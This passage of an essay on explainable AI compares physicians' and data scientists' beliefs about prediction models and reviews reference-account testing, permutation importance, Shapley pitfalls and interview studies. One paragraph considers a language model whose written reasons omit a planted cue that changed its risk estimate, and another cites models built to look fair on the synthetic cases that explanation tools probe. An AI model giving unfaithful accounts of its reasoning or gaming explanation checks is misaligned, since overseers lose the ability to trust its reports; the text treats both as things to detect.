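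Many of the data scientists Collaris and Weerts interviewed misunderstood what the techniques do. Some expected importance to combine the two measurements, which Collaris calls "totally incompatible". Cursor does not report how many people they interviewed, so it is unclear how common each misunderstanding is.

Other definitions of importance add to the confusion. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) distinguishes how strongly an input is associated with the outcome on its own from how much is lost when it is removed from the full set of inputs. Creatinine could score high on the first measure and near zero on the second. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) separates importance to a model, which an engineer needs for finding bugs, from importance in nature, which a scientist needs for finding the genes behind a disease. A score that suits one purpose may not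 suit the other. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025), even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble separating causes within a model from causes in the world.

Averages can also mislead. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) describes the usual way to rank inputs for a whole model, which is to average the absolute size of each input's attributions over all cases. If creatinine adds 20 points to the score of one patient in 20 and nothing to the rest, and white-cell count moves every patient's score by 1 point, both inputs average 1 point. A data scientist who sees only the ranking would not know that creatinine dominates the score for a small group of patients.

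### When two explanations disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results can conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They worried when the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them in a different order, or gave the same input opposite signs. Almost none worried about differences in the numbers themselves, since the methods use different scales.

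The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share of the top inputs that have the same position in both. Suppose one method's top three inputs for a patient are, in order, prior admissions, ward code and age, and another's are prior admissions, creatinine and ward code. Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 1/3 because only prior admissions has the same position in both lists.

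They then compared six methods on several models. One was a neural network that used seven facts about a criminal defendant to predict whether COMPAS, a US tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, would rate the defendant as high risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so facts near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Agreement also depended on how the researchers divided up the input. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between two methods that scored whole patches of the image and 0.001 between two others that scored single pixels.

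In a separate exercise, 25 graduate students, researchers, data scientists and engineers each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. When they thought a pair disagreed, they could choose the explanation they would rely on or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP, a way of computing Shapley values, in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and one of the gradient methods in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. In another 32%, the reason was that one explanation matched their intuition better, so these AI experts were also judging explanations by plausibility.

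Fourteen participants said they had encountered such disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm, and five had no way to resolve the disagreements. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper combines the first two groups into a figure of 86%, but this is 12 of 14 people, too few for so precise a figure. Still, the interviews and the exercise both suggest that many data scientists lack a settled way to check an explanation.

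### Building a reference account

A reference account provides such a check. Krishna and colleagues point out that the true importance of a model's inputs is typically unavailable in real applications, which is a good reason not to expect a complete account of a complex model. But anyone who can run the readmission model on altered records can test many individual claims about it without seeing its code.

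The first step is to list claims that a test could refute, preferably from both physicians and data scientists. "If creatinine rises from 1 to 3 mg/dL and nothing else changes, the score goes up for most patients" is testable because it specifies the change, the output and the group of patients, while "Kidney function matters to the model" is too vague. Writing down in advance which result would count against a claim makes it harder to explain away an unexpected result.

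A transparent model makes some of the testing unnecessary. If the readmission model were a GAM, the data scientists could read the effect of creatinine from its curve. The loss in accuracy may be small. In the income study by Kaur and colleagues, the GAM was right on 90.7% of test cases and a more opaque model on 90.4%. But the GAM has to be the model in use. A GAM fitted afterwards to imitate the deployed model is another explanation, and its faithfulness needs testing too.

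The hospital could also plant a known cue, as Kaur and colleagues did with the false ages. It could train a copy of its model on records in which some returning patients have an invented ward code, then confirm that adding this code to a record raises the copy's score. The hospital would then know that the copy relies on the code, and could test whether physicians, data scientists or an explanation method find it. This would not show what the deployed model relies on, because the hospital trained that model on different records.

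For an opaque model already in use, the main method is to change its inputs and record how the output changes, as in the earlier test of creatinine. The size and direction of the effect can differ greatly between patients, so the account should include the spread as well as the average.

Claims about which inputs matter most need a different test. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one input no longer carries any information about the patient it belongs to. *Logic Constraints to Feature Importances* (2021) describes methods of this kind, which disturb the values of one input across a set of cases and record the change in a measure of the model's errors. To do this for the ward code, the data scientists shuffle the column of ward codes so that each patient gets some other patient's code, and leave the rest of the record alone. They repeat the shuffle several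 times, because any single one might be unusual:

importance of an input = S − (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_K) / K

S is the model's performance on the intact data, and S₁ to S_K are its performance after each of K separate shuffles of that input. The data should be records that the model was not trained on, since a model can rely on quirks of its training data that don't help with new patients.

A common measure of performance for a model like this is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who returned within 30 days than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In an invented example, the readmission model has an AUC of 0.78 on intact data, and the data scientists shuffle each input several times.

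| Input shuffled | Mean AUC after shuffling | Drop in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prior admissions | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Ward code | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Age | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Creatinine | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| White-cell count | 0.77 | 0.01 |

Shuffling the ward codes reduces the number of patient pairs the model ranks correctly from 78 in every 100 to 72. Ordering the features by the size of their drops gives the reference ranking for the example: prior admissions, ward code, age, creatinine and white-cell count. A physician who ranked creatinine first and ward code last would be wrong about this model, even if that order accurately described what makes patients ill.

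The ranking doesn't show whether a higher white-cell count raises or lowers the score. The last two drops in AUC differ by only 0.01, and with a few hundred patients their order could reverse in a new sample. The AUC also depends on who actually returned, so the drop measures how much an input helps the model rank patients, which can differ from how much it moves the scores. If white-cell count moved every score up or down by a few points with no relation to who returned, shuffling it might barely change the AUC, even though the model was responding to it. To test a claim about the scores themselves, the data scientists should record how far each score moves after the shuffle.

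### When inputs are correlated

Permutation importance can fail badly when inputs are related. Shuffling the ward codes will assign some 80-year-old men to the maternity ward. The training data contains no such patients, so the model's score for them depends on how the algorithm happens to extrapolate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Hooker and Mentch, who found that permutation methods can be highly misleading for this reason. Part of the ward code's 0.06 might come from the model's behaviour on patients who could not exist.

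One remedy is to shuffle ward codes only among patients of similar age and the same sex. This removes most of the impossible patients, but the shuffled codes still reflect age and sex, so the drop now measures what the ward code adds beyond them. If this drop were 0.04, neither figure would be the "true" importance, and the account should include both and how the data scientists produced them.

Correlation can also hide an input that matters. Suppose the hospital adds a sixth input, the estimated filtration rate, which laboratories calculate largely from creatinine. When the data scientists shuffle creatinine, the model can still get most of the same information from the filtration rate, and vice versa. Shuffling each input alone might cause a drop of only 0.01, even if shuffling both together causes a drop of 0.05. Someone who read the two figures separately would conclude that the model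 hardly uses kidney function. Shuffling closely related inputs as a group avoids this problem, but someone has to know that they are related. Physicians may be better at recognizing related inputs than data scientists. In the income study, only three of 11 data scientists noticed that two inputs both recorded education.

Kumar and colleagues go further and call it "inherently misleading" to change some of a case's inputs before running the model on it. This objection applies to most of the tests in a reference account. It is strongest when the altered records are unlike any real ones, because the model's outputs on them reveal little about how it treats actual patients. It is weaker when the change could happen, such as a rise in creatinine from 1 to 1.5 in a patient whose other inputs are compatible with either value. A careful tester would count the altered records that fall outside the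 range of real ones and leave them out.

The last step is to record what the tests did not settle. For the readmission model, part of the account might read as follows.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies more on ward code than on creatinine | AUC drops of 0.06 and 0.02 | Supported, subject to a check on correlated inputs |
| Higher creatinine raises everyone's score | Scores barely move for patients with many prior admissions | False |
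| The model can tell infection from steroid use | Patients with the same five inputs always get the same score | False |
| The ward code helps because some wards discharge patients too early | None, since the records do not show who left too early | Untested |
| The model will still rank patients well after the wards reorganise | None until new records arrive | Untested |

Checking the third claim requires only the list of inputs, not an experiment. Physicians and data scientists can disagree about the last two claims, but nobody can yet calculate either group's error.

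### Why an explanation cannot be the reference

An attribution is itself a claim about the model, and different methods produce different results, so a SHAP ranking is a risky reference even though it would be quicker to obtain. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that explain single predictions of models based on decision trees. On both synthetic and public data, the methods differed notably in the size of the contribution they assigned to an input, and even in its sign. If one chart shows that age raised a patient's score and another shows that age lowered it, using either chart as the reference would mean marking some people wrong for agreeing with the other.

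Martens and colleagues describe two other ways an explanation can go wrong, with examples from credit scoring. It can be unfaithful, as when it lists "employment stability" as a reason although the model does not use it. It can also be unstable. The software often approximates Shapley values by random sampling, so two runs on the same model and applicant with different random seeds may produce different lists of important inputs.

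Exact calculation would fix the instability but leave a deeper problem, which Kumar and colleagues show algebraically. Some versions of Shapley values credit an input for what its value reveals about the patient's likely score. Suppose patients with as many prior admissions as Mr A score 10 points above average, as do patients with his creatinine level, and patients with both score 12 points above average. Because the two inputs overlap, whichever is added second contributes only 2 points, compared with 10 for the first. If these are the only inputs, each gets 6 points, the average of what it contributes when added first and when added second.

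Now suppose the records list creatinine twice, in two different units, and the model's scores stay exactly the same. The 12 points are now split among three inputs. Prior admissions contributes 10 points in the third of possible orders where it comes first and 2 in the rest, for an average of about 4.7. The two creatinine columns get about 3.7 each, or 7.3 together. A reader of the first chart would conclude that prior admissions and creatinine matter equally for Mr A, while a reader of the second would probably give creatinine the larger share. This difference comes entirely from how someone laid out the table.

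Developers can also manipulate explanations. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP generates to compute its values. As a result, the explanations made the models look fair. A developer could fool a careless shuffling test in the same way, which is another reason to keep altered records realistic.

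Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the problem is unavoidable. If an explanation matched an opaque model completely, people could use it in place of the model, which would then no longer be opaque. They conclude that an explanation made after the fact is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This seems right for an explanation of everything a model does, but too strong for a single claim. An attribution chart may describe the whole readmission model poorly and still be right that a particular patient's ward code raised the score. The data scientists can check this by substituting the codes of other wards that treat similar patients. If the score usually falls by about as much as the chart indicates, they can add the claim to the reference account, with the test as evidence. The test should alter records differently from the attribution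 method, since repeating the method's calculation would tend to confirm its result.

The same applies to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write out reasons for its answers. Afroogh and colleagues call these reasons self-explanations. Suppose the hospital asked a language model to estimate each patient's risk from discharge notes, and it wrote that a patient was at high risk "because of poor kidney function". That sentence is part of the model's output, like the risk estimate. The reason it gives could make sense for kidney patients but have had no effect on the estimate.

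The methods above can be adapted to test written reasoning, which Afroogh and colleagues do not do. The hospital could delete the kidney results from the notes and see whether the estimates fall, running each note several times because a language model's answers can vary. It could also add a cue to the notes, such as "A colleague put the risk at 80%." Suppose this raised the estimate in 40 of 100 notes by more than it varied between runs, and the written reasons mentioned the colleague in only 10 of those. In the other 30, anyone who relied on the reasons would have missed something that changed the answer. Even if the reasons had mentioned the colleague in all 40, that would be only weak evidence about the model's reasons in other cases.

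### When the developers' account is enough

Some methods for designing software skip these tests and use the developers' understanding as the standard. Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022), in *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, reviewed 79 papers on such methods and interviewed 19 people who work in software development. Eiband and colleagues (2018) proposed one of these methods, which uses three mental models. The expert mental model is an ideal version of what a user might believe about the key components of the algorithm. The user mental model is how users actually see the system. Designers record where the two match and differ, then use this to form a target mental model of the parts that seem relevant and useful enough to explain.

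Tsai and Brusilovsky used this method for a system that recommends people to each other. They wrote an expert model covering five recommendation models, surveyed 14 people to build the user model, and worked out the target model with another 15. They then designed and evaluated 25 ways of explaining the recommendations. Chazette and colleagues recommend a similar comparison when testing a finished system. If a user's mental model differs from the expert model, developers should look for a misunderstanding or a fault in the explanations.

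As with the thermostat, this is reasonable for anything the developers decided themselves. The data scientists know that the readmission model predicts a return within 30 days, which cut-off triggers a flag, and what each ward code stands for. If a physician thinks the score is the risk of dying, they can correct her without running an experiment. The target mental model also helps people choose which of the endless possible claims about a model to test, which testing itself can't do. Asking what the model's users need to know is a good way to choose.

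It is not enough to establish what the model learned from data. Chazette and colleagues note that data scientists often struggle to understand how a model produces its outputs. If the data scientists and the physicians all believed that the ward code hardly matters, a comparison of their mental models would record a match, and nobody would look further. Shuffling the ward code column would expose the mistake, because the model's performance would drop by 0.06, and the test takes little work for a model with five inputs.

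## What studies of both groups have found

Researchers could measure the gap directly by asking domain experts and AI experts the same questions about one model, then scoring both sets of answers against a reference account. Five studies bear on the gap less directly. In two, researchers interviewed both groups about explanations. In two others, they heard mainly from AI developers about working with specialists. In the fifth, they surveyed AI experts and the general public about AI's effects on society.

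### A prediction tool for intensive care

The Zurich study comes closest to measuring the gap, because its clinicians and developers were discussing the same model. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed both groups at University Hospital Zurich as they designed a tool together between October 2020 and December 2021. The tool estimates the risk that a patient who has bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm will, within the next 48 hours, develop delayed cerebral ischemia, in which part of the brain gets too little blood.

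The system averages the outputs of two models. One uses ten facts known at admission, such as age, diabetes and standard grades for the severity of the bleed. The other uses blood results that change during the stay, including creatinine and white-cell count. The team trained both on records of 143 patients, 48% of whom had developed the complication. The combined score had an AUC of about 0.75. The screen showed Shapley values for every input, as a bar chart for the admission facts and as a heat map over time for the blood results.

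The researchers first surveyed 95 physicians and nurses, but no developers, before a prototype was available. The clinicians watched a video about the tool, read about a patient with ambiguous symptoms, and said how they would assess the risk with and without the tool and what would help them trust it. Their intention to use it averaged 6.37 out of 7.

Three clinicians and three developers then spent 90 minutes in a focus group on what explainability meant for this tool. The clinicians stressed how little time they had. One senior physician wanted to see within minutes whether a high score made sense and justified an emergency scan.

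Finally, the researchers held 11 interviews. In seven, clinicians thought aloud while looking at the prototype. The other four were about explainability in general, without the prototype, and included people from both groups.

From the interviews, Bienefeld and colleagues drew three differences:

| Question | Developers | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| What is an explanation for? | Understanding what the model is doing | Checking that the result is clinically plausible |
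| What is the most reliable source? | The data | The patient, with the prediction as one piece of evidence among several |
| What should the model draw on? | New patterns in the data | Established medical knowledge |

The developers added the Shapley values so clinicians could follow the model. One senior physician found the chart of admission facts sensible but did not find the heat map of blood results useful, saying "I am not a mathematician". The physician wanted to know what had happened to the patient on the day the score was high. Another pointed out that the tool cannot examine patients, so it would miss one who could no longer move an arm.

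The third difference was less clear-cut. A junior physician accepted the severity grades, whose link to the complication is well known, but wondered whether the contribution from a high white-cell count was a random correlation. A senior physician had similar doubts about creatinine, which kept appearing although the literature did not connect it with the complication. But the senior physician also wondered whether the machine might be right and they had found a new biomarker, which is much the same hope the developers had.

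At the start of the study, both groups considered explainability important. They diverged once clinicians saw an actual explanation, so a survey limited to whether explainability matters would have shown agreement.

### What the Zurich study supports

The three differences mostly concern what people want from an explanation, how they judge a patient, and when they will believe a prediction. Bienefeld and colleagues accurately call them differences in mental models "of XAI" (explainable AI), since they did not ask both groups how this particular model behaves. They looked for themes in the transcripts and did not score the gap between the groups.

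A few remarks come closer to beliefs about the model. Developers said that it had selected the most relevant factors, while the junior physician suspected that one of them, white-cell count, was there by chance. This suspicion was reasonable, since the model was trained on only 143 patients. Shuffling the white-cell counts of new patients would show whether they improved the model's predictions, but the study reports no such test.

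The senior physician who did not find the heat map useful asked whether the risk would go down after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull. This question could have become a test too. Mannitol usually raises the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood, which is one of the model's inputs, so the score might well change. Both groups could have predicted whether it would rise or fall, and the developers could have run the model to see who was right. The result would apply only to the score, and Bienefeld and colleagues warn that clinicians might mistake a lower score for a lower risk, because the model had learned only correlations.

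The paper reports 112 participants, the sum of 95 survey responses, six people in the focus group and 11 interviews. This total is right only if nobody took part twice. In that case, the researchers interviewed just one developer, because the paper describes four and three were in the focus group. The other 13 people in the focus group and interviews would be clinicians who had not answered the survey.

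However, the reported response rate of 88.79% implies that the researchers invited 107 clinicians to take the survey and 12 did not respond. At least one of the 13 must therefore have been counted twice or never invited, perhaps because they joined the unit later. More overlap seems likely, since clinicians who gave up time to help design the tool had probably also answered the survey.

The comparison included at most four developers, too few to show how developers in general think. Only one was a data scientist. The others were a product designer who specialised in visualisation and two software engineers, and the paper does not report whether these three had any training in machine learning. None of the developers thought aloud while looking at the prototype, so the researchers compared clinicians' reactions to the prototype with developers' more general remarks.

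### Agreement about heat maps

A study of chest X-ray systems in Thailand had more balanced groups. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts for 20 to 30 minutes each. The radiologists had used such systems daily for about four years. Most of the AI experts worked at universities, and three were physicians by training, so the groups were not entirely separate.

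The interviews covered transparency, trust, the user interface, and what users need to know about a system. The groups agreed on most of these topics. Both thought radiologists need to know why a system flags something and where it tends to fail, but do not need to understand the algorithm. Both considered heat maps and confidence scores essential, regarded the AI as a second opinion, and wanted an easy way to report errors.

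Radiologists and AI experts differed mainly in emphasis. Radiologists wanted urgent findings first, an uncluttered screen, and a heat map they could switch off while they formed their own view. AI experts put more weight on describing the training data and the system's blind spots, and some suggested explanations written like short radiology reports. Radiologists said they had learned a system's weaknesses by using it, while AI experts favoured teaching users about its scope and limits.

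Some of this contrast may come from how the interviews were done. The researchers asked radiologists about clinical use and AI experts about development, which would encourage different answers even from people who thought alike. They also did not show both groups the same system or example. The radiologists were thinking of products they had used and the AI experts of systems they had worked on, so two people could disagree about heat maps because they were picturing different ones. The paper's abstract reports "significant discrepancies" between how developers design transparency and how clinicians interpret outputs, though in the interviews the two groups mostly agreed but had different priorities.

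The points on which the two groups agreed need as much checking as their differences. One AI expert said that a heat map "shows what the AI is looking at", and a radiologist similarly said that it let him see what the AI saw. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong cite evaluations on chest X-rays in which such maps were unreliable at locating abnormalities and did not always give the same result twice. If that applies to the systems these two people had in mind, they shared a mistaken belief. Another AI expert, who was one of the three physicians, was more careful and warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heat map is in the right place.

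The radiologists also made testable claims. They said the systems repeatedly mistook harmless things, such as nipple shadows or heart monitor leads, for disease. Researchers could test this on a particular system by running it on X-rays of healthy lungs with and without visible leads and comparing the number of false alarms. They could also ask the developers to predict the result first. The study did neither, and could not have without a common system.

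### Hearing about one group from the other

Developers who work with specialists every day notice many misunderstandings, but their accounts of them are second-hand. Two studies rely heavily on such accounts.

*Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Hummel, Lorenz-Artz and colleagues, 2026) examines a project at GGzE, a Dutch mental health institution. The algorithm estimates the risk that a hospital patient with severe mental illness will attempt or die by suicide within a month. The main participants were the two data scientists who led the project. The researchers studied project documents and asked the team what had gone wrong and how they had dealt with it. Psychologists and psychiatrists had advised the project throughout, but the researchers learned their views mostly through the development team, which they acknowledge as a key limitation.

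*How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) examines what communication gaps AI developers faced and how they overcame them. The researchers interviewed three data scientists and a strategy consultant at IBM, in ten sessions. These four built models for other teams in the company and then handed the models over. They described their projects, and most also went through slides and documents they had used to explain their work. The researchers did not interview the other teams, and they describe their account as one-sided.

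In the Dutch project, the groups disagreed more about the data than about the model. Clinicians considered a suicide prevention questionnaire the most promising source of predictors, but the data scientists found a recently completed one for only about 22% of cases. Clinicians suspected that colleagues often filled it in only for patients who already seemed at risk. If so, a model that relied on it might work poorly for other patients.

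The groups also had different explanations for the low number of recorded incidents. The data scientists thought data might be missing, while the clinicians thought staff might not always have been able to tell whether a patient had intended to die. Either problem would affect what the model learns, but these are beliefs about the records and the patients, not about how the model uses the records.

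The data scientists first aimed for predictive performance and chose a complex model. Clinicians said predictive performance was not enough, because they needed to know why a patient's risk was high. The team came to agree and made explainability a core requirement. Clinicians also rejected a proposal to use the algorithm to decide which patients should get the questionnaire. The team accepted their suggestion that the algorithm instead alert staff when a patient's mood seemed to decline and nobody had filled in the questionnaire recently.

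The case study also shows how the two groups could form different beliefs about the model itself. The team wanted to include the quality of the relationship between patient and therapist, but the records had no measure of it. They instead used the number of main practitioners a patient had during the stay, while recognising that this might not reflect the relationship. If an explanation listed "therapeutic relationship" as a reason for a high score, a psychiatrist who did not know how the team built that input might think the model had detected mistrust, when the input was only a count of practitioners. The study does not report that anyone made this mistake, but the data scientists could prevent it by giving the input a more literal name.

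The IBM interviews contain more direct reports of false beliefs about models. The consultant recalled that people used to systems with fixed rules would pick out one data point and say it should always produce a match, although the model weighed it together with others. Some also expected every revision to make the model more accurate, and thought something was broken when it did not. One data scientist said that defect reports often came from people who didn't understand how the model worked.

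The first of these beliefs could be a form of projection by specialists, or a habit carried over from older software. Nobody asked the people said to hold it. Some of the reported defects may also have been real, and the developers may have been too quick to attribute them to ignorance. To find out, the researchers would have needed to interview both groups about particular cases and rerun the model on those cases.

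Piorkowski and colleagues group the problems into gaps in knowledge, trust and expectations. Both sides had knowledge gaps, since specialists also had to teach the developers what the data meant. In one project, the specialists already had an idea of a "near match" between records, and a data scientist showed them how the code measured it. Precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model flags) were harder to explain. The consultant spent two to three days on three slides about them, and his audience understood the terms better afterwards but still could not see what they meant for the business.

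### The same questions for both groups

Interviews suit a first look at what people think, but the gap between two groups is hard to measure when they have answered different questions. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, 2024) avoided this problem in a survey that gave 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public the same scales for 71 scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or driving cars. The abstract gives the public sample as 1,110, but the analysis uses 1,100, which matches the 1,354 people recruited minus 254 exclusions. A journal version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in 2026.

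Each person rated 15 randomly chosen scenarios on how likely they were to happen within ten years, how risky and useful they were, and how good or bad they were overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100.

| Average rating | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to happen | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Good overall | −4.0 | −19.7 |

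All four differences were statistically significant, although Brauner and colleagues describe the effects as generally small. The groups also ordered the 71 scenarios similarly, with average ratings that correlated at 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for overall value. Ratings can correlate highly even if one group rates everything 15 points higher than the other.

Experts rated the scenarios as more likely on average, but for some scenarios the difference was larger and in the opposite direction. Experts gave −21.6 to AI leading to personal loneliness, compared with 25.9 from the public, and −76.0 to AI destroying humanity, compared with −19.8. These single-scenario results are less certain than the overall averages because each expert rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts would have rated any one of them, compared with about 230 members of the public.

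The survey compared AI experts with a public sample meant to resemble the German population rather than specialists in any field, so it did not measure the gap between a model's developers and its expert reviewers. Participants rated scenarios about what AI might do to people and society, and several of the scales measured judgements of good and bad. A radiologist could agree with every AI expert in the survey without knowing which inputs the readmission model uses. The forecasts also cannot be checked yet, because the ten years are not over. Brauner and colleagues caution that experts are only slightly better than laypeople at such predictions, so the experts' ratings cannot serve as the correct answers.

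The design would still work for a single model. Researchers could replace the 71 scenarios with statements about the readmission model, such as "Raising creatinine from 1 to 3 mg/dL raises the score for most patients", and ask physicians and data scientists to rate how likely each is to be true. They could test each statement within days, unlike a forecast about society.

None of the five studies gave domain experts and AI experts the same questions about one model and then scored their answers against tests of that model.

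| Study | What the researchers elicited | From whom | Reference account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bienefeld and colleagues | Willingness to use one prediction tool, and views on explaining it | 95 clinicians in a survey, 3 clinicians and 3 developers in a focus group, and 11 interviews, mostly with clinicians | None |
| Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong | Views on transparency and trust in various chest X-ray systems | 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts | None |
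| Hummel and colleagues | Problems in developing one algorithm, and the team's responses | 2 data scientists, with clinicians' views mostly second-hand | None for anyone's beliefs, though the team measured the algorithm's performance |
| Piorkowski and colleagues | Developers' accounts of communication problems | 3 data scientists and 1 strategy consultant | None |
| Brauner and colleagues | Ratings of 71 possible effects of AI | 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public | None, since the scenarios concern the next ten years |

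## Drawing out and scoring what people say they believe

To compute the gap, researchers need the physicians' and data scientists' beliefs about the readmission model in a form they can score. In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They found that researchers' choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is.

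In their workshop proposal, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues group the methods into four families and warn that the methods' differing assumptions make results hard to compare. The last column of the table gives one likely assumption behind each family.

| Family | Examples | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher asks | Interviews, open-text questions | People can put their beliefs into words on request |
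| The participant talks | Thinking aloud, explaining the system to someone else | Beliefs come out while people work or teach |
| The participant makes something | Free drawing, card sorting | Beliefs consist of parts and connections |
| The participant judges set items | Comprehension scales, prediction tests | The researchers already know which beliefs to ask about |

If a hospital interviewed its physicians but sent its data scientists a questionnaire, it could not tell whether the two groups' answers differed because of their beliefs or because of how they were asked.

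The review also found that some studies ask about one particular system and others about a whole class of systems. When the question is about a class, two people may give different answers only because they are picturing different systems, as in the Thai interviews about chest X-ray systems. The review found too that people describe AI systems through analogies, or as if they were human. A physician might say that the model behaves "like a nervous junior doctor". To score that answer, the interviewer has to ask what the junior doctor would do with a particular patient.

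Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy offer nine practical guidelines meant to help researchers choose methods more deliberately and make studies easier to compare. Their findings imply at least that, when comparing two groups, researchers should name the model and its version in every question and take both groups through the same methods in the same order.

### An order for the methods

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues listed about a dozen elicitation methods, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and updated the list in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). They recommend using more than one method, because a person who does well on one task may do badly on another. In one study they cite, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting what it would do.

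When a study combines methods, participants learn something from each task about what the researchers have in mind, so it makes sense to start with the tasks that reveal least.

The interviewer starts with an open question, such as "How do you think this program arrives at its score?", and then follows up using only the participant's own words. If a physician mentions kidneys, the interviewer can ask what she means, but should not be the first to say "creatinine". Hoffman and colleagues note that interview results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill, so the same people should interview both groups.

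Next, participants think aloud while they go through a few real cases and their scores. This produces rich material, but transcribing and analysing it takes a long time. Thinking aloud can also encourage projection. According to Mueller and colleagues, people who work with an AI system come to imagine themselves as the system doing the work. A physician who starts by describing the system may therefore shift to giving her own assessment of the patient. After each case, the interviewer can go back over her remarks and ask which were about the system.

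Participants then explain the model to another person, such as a colleague who is about to start using its scores. People often overestimate how well they understand a complex system, and Hoffman and colleagues report that having to explain it can correct this. A physician may realize while explaining the model that she doesn't know how it handles a missing blood result. But explaining also improves understanding, so the task can change the beliefs it is meant to record. Researchers should therefore keep the earlier answers and score them separately. If they retest people after a training course, they also need a comparison group that did the explaining task but did not take the course.

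The fourth task is to draw the mental model as boxes and arrows, with a plus or minus sign on each arrow to show whether one thing raises or lowers another. Diagrams can be thorough and are easier to score than transcripts, but they take time to make. Data scientists probably draw them more often than physicians do, so both groups should practise first on an unrelated subject, such as what makes a train late.

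In the usual card-sorting task, people group concepts by similarity, which reveals little about how they think a process works. For the readmission model, it would be more useful to have participants rank cards by how much they think each piece of information affects the score. The cards could show the model's five inputs and three things it doesn't use, such as the patient's current drugs.

Structured lists, such as a set of cards to rank, belong at the end of the interview because they suggest answers. Suppose a physician talks for half an hour without mentioning the ward code, then ranks it second out of eight cards. She may have believed this all along and thought it too dull to mention, or she may have inferred that the ward code mattered because it had a card. If she had seen the cards first, she might also have mentioned the ward code in the interview, and the researchers would have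 recorded it as her own idea. The cards are still necessary because someone who never mentions age may think it too obvious to say.

A few other tasks also belong at the end. In a "glitch detector" task, people look for errors researchers have planted in an explanation, such as "the program checks which drugs the patient takes". Participants may miss an error because of what Hoffman and colleagues call a knowledge shield, an argument that lets people keep an oversimplified view. For example, a physician who is sure that creatinine matters might see that a score did not change with it and decide the model "must have allowed for her age". In ShadowBox Lite, people list what is right and wrong with an explanation and then compare their list with an expert's. This teaches them the expert's view, so nothing they say afterwards can count as their original belief.

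### Keeping the comparison fair

Both groups should see the same cases and hear the same wording, without machine-learning jargon. Data scientists use "feature importance" in several senses, and a physician may not know the term, so it is clearer to ask "Which piece of information changes the score most?" Medical terms need explaining too. A data scientist may misjudge a case only because they do not know that a creatinine of 3 mg/dL is high, so the sheet should give the normal range.

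The groups should also have the same access to outside help. Data scientists can check their notes or rerun the model, but physicians usually cannot. If the study is about what people believe now, nobody should consult anything. A study that instead measured what each group could find out would let both use their normal tools.

Participants should state how confident they are in each answer. Suppose 40% of each group wrongly believes that higher creatinine raises everyone's score, but the physicians who believe it are 55% sure and the data scientists 95% sure. The two groups have the same error rate, but the data scientists are much less likely to check their belief. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a seminar on evaluating explanations, recommends asking for confidence. It also recommends analysing each question separately instead of adding up the correct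 answers, because some questions are harder than others. An "I don't know" option is also useful, since some people have no belief to report and would otherwise invent one.

### Asking about patients and the model separately

Even a carefully worded question about the model can produce an answer about patients. Researchers can detect this by asking each question twice, once about patients and once about the model:

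- "Two patients are alike except that one has a creatinine of 1 and the other a creatinine of 3. How much more likely is the second to return within 30 days, in percentage points?"
- "The program scores the same two patients. How much higher is the second patient's score, in percentage points?"

Here are four physicians' answers, again invented.

| Physician | Difference in the chance of return | Difference in the score |
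|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 |
| B | 8 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 2 |

A, B and C disagree about patients, and their answers about the model differ in almost the same way. But they are all describing the same model, which gives these two patients one pair of scores, so at most one of them can be exactly right. This pattern suggests that they are projecting their beliefs about patients onto the model. D believes that creatinine matters much more for patients than for the model, so she has separated the two questions, though she may be wrong about both.

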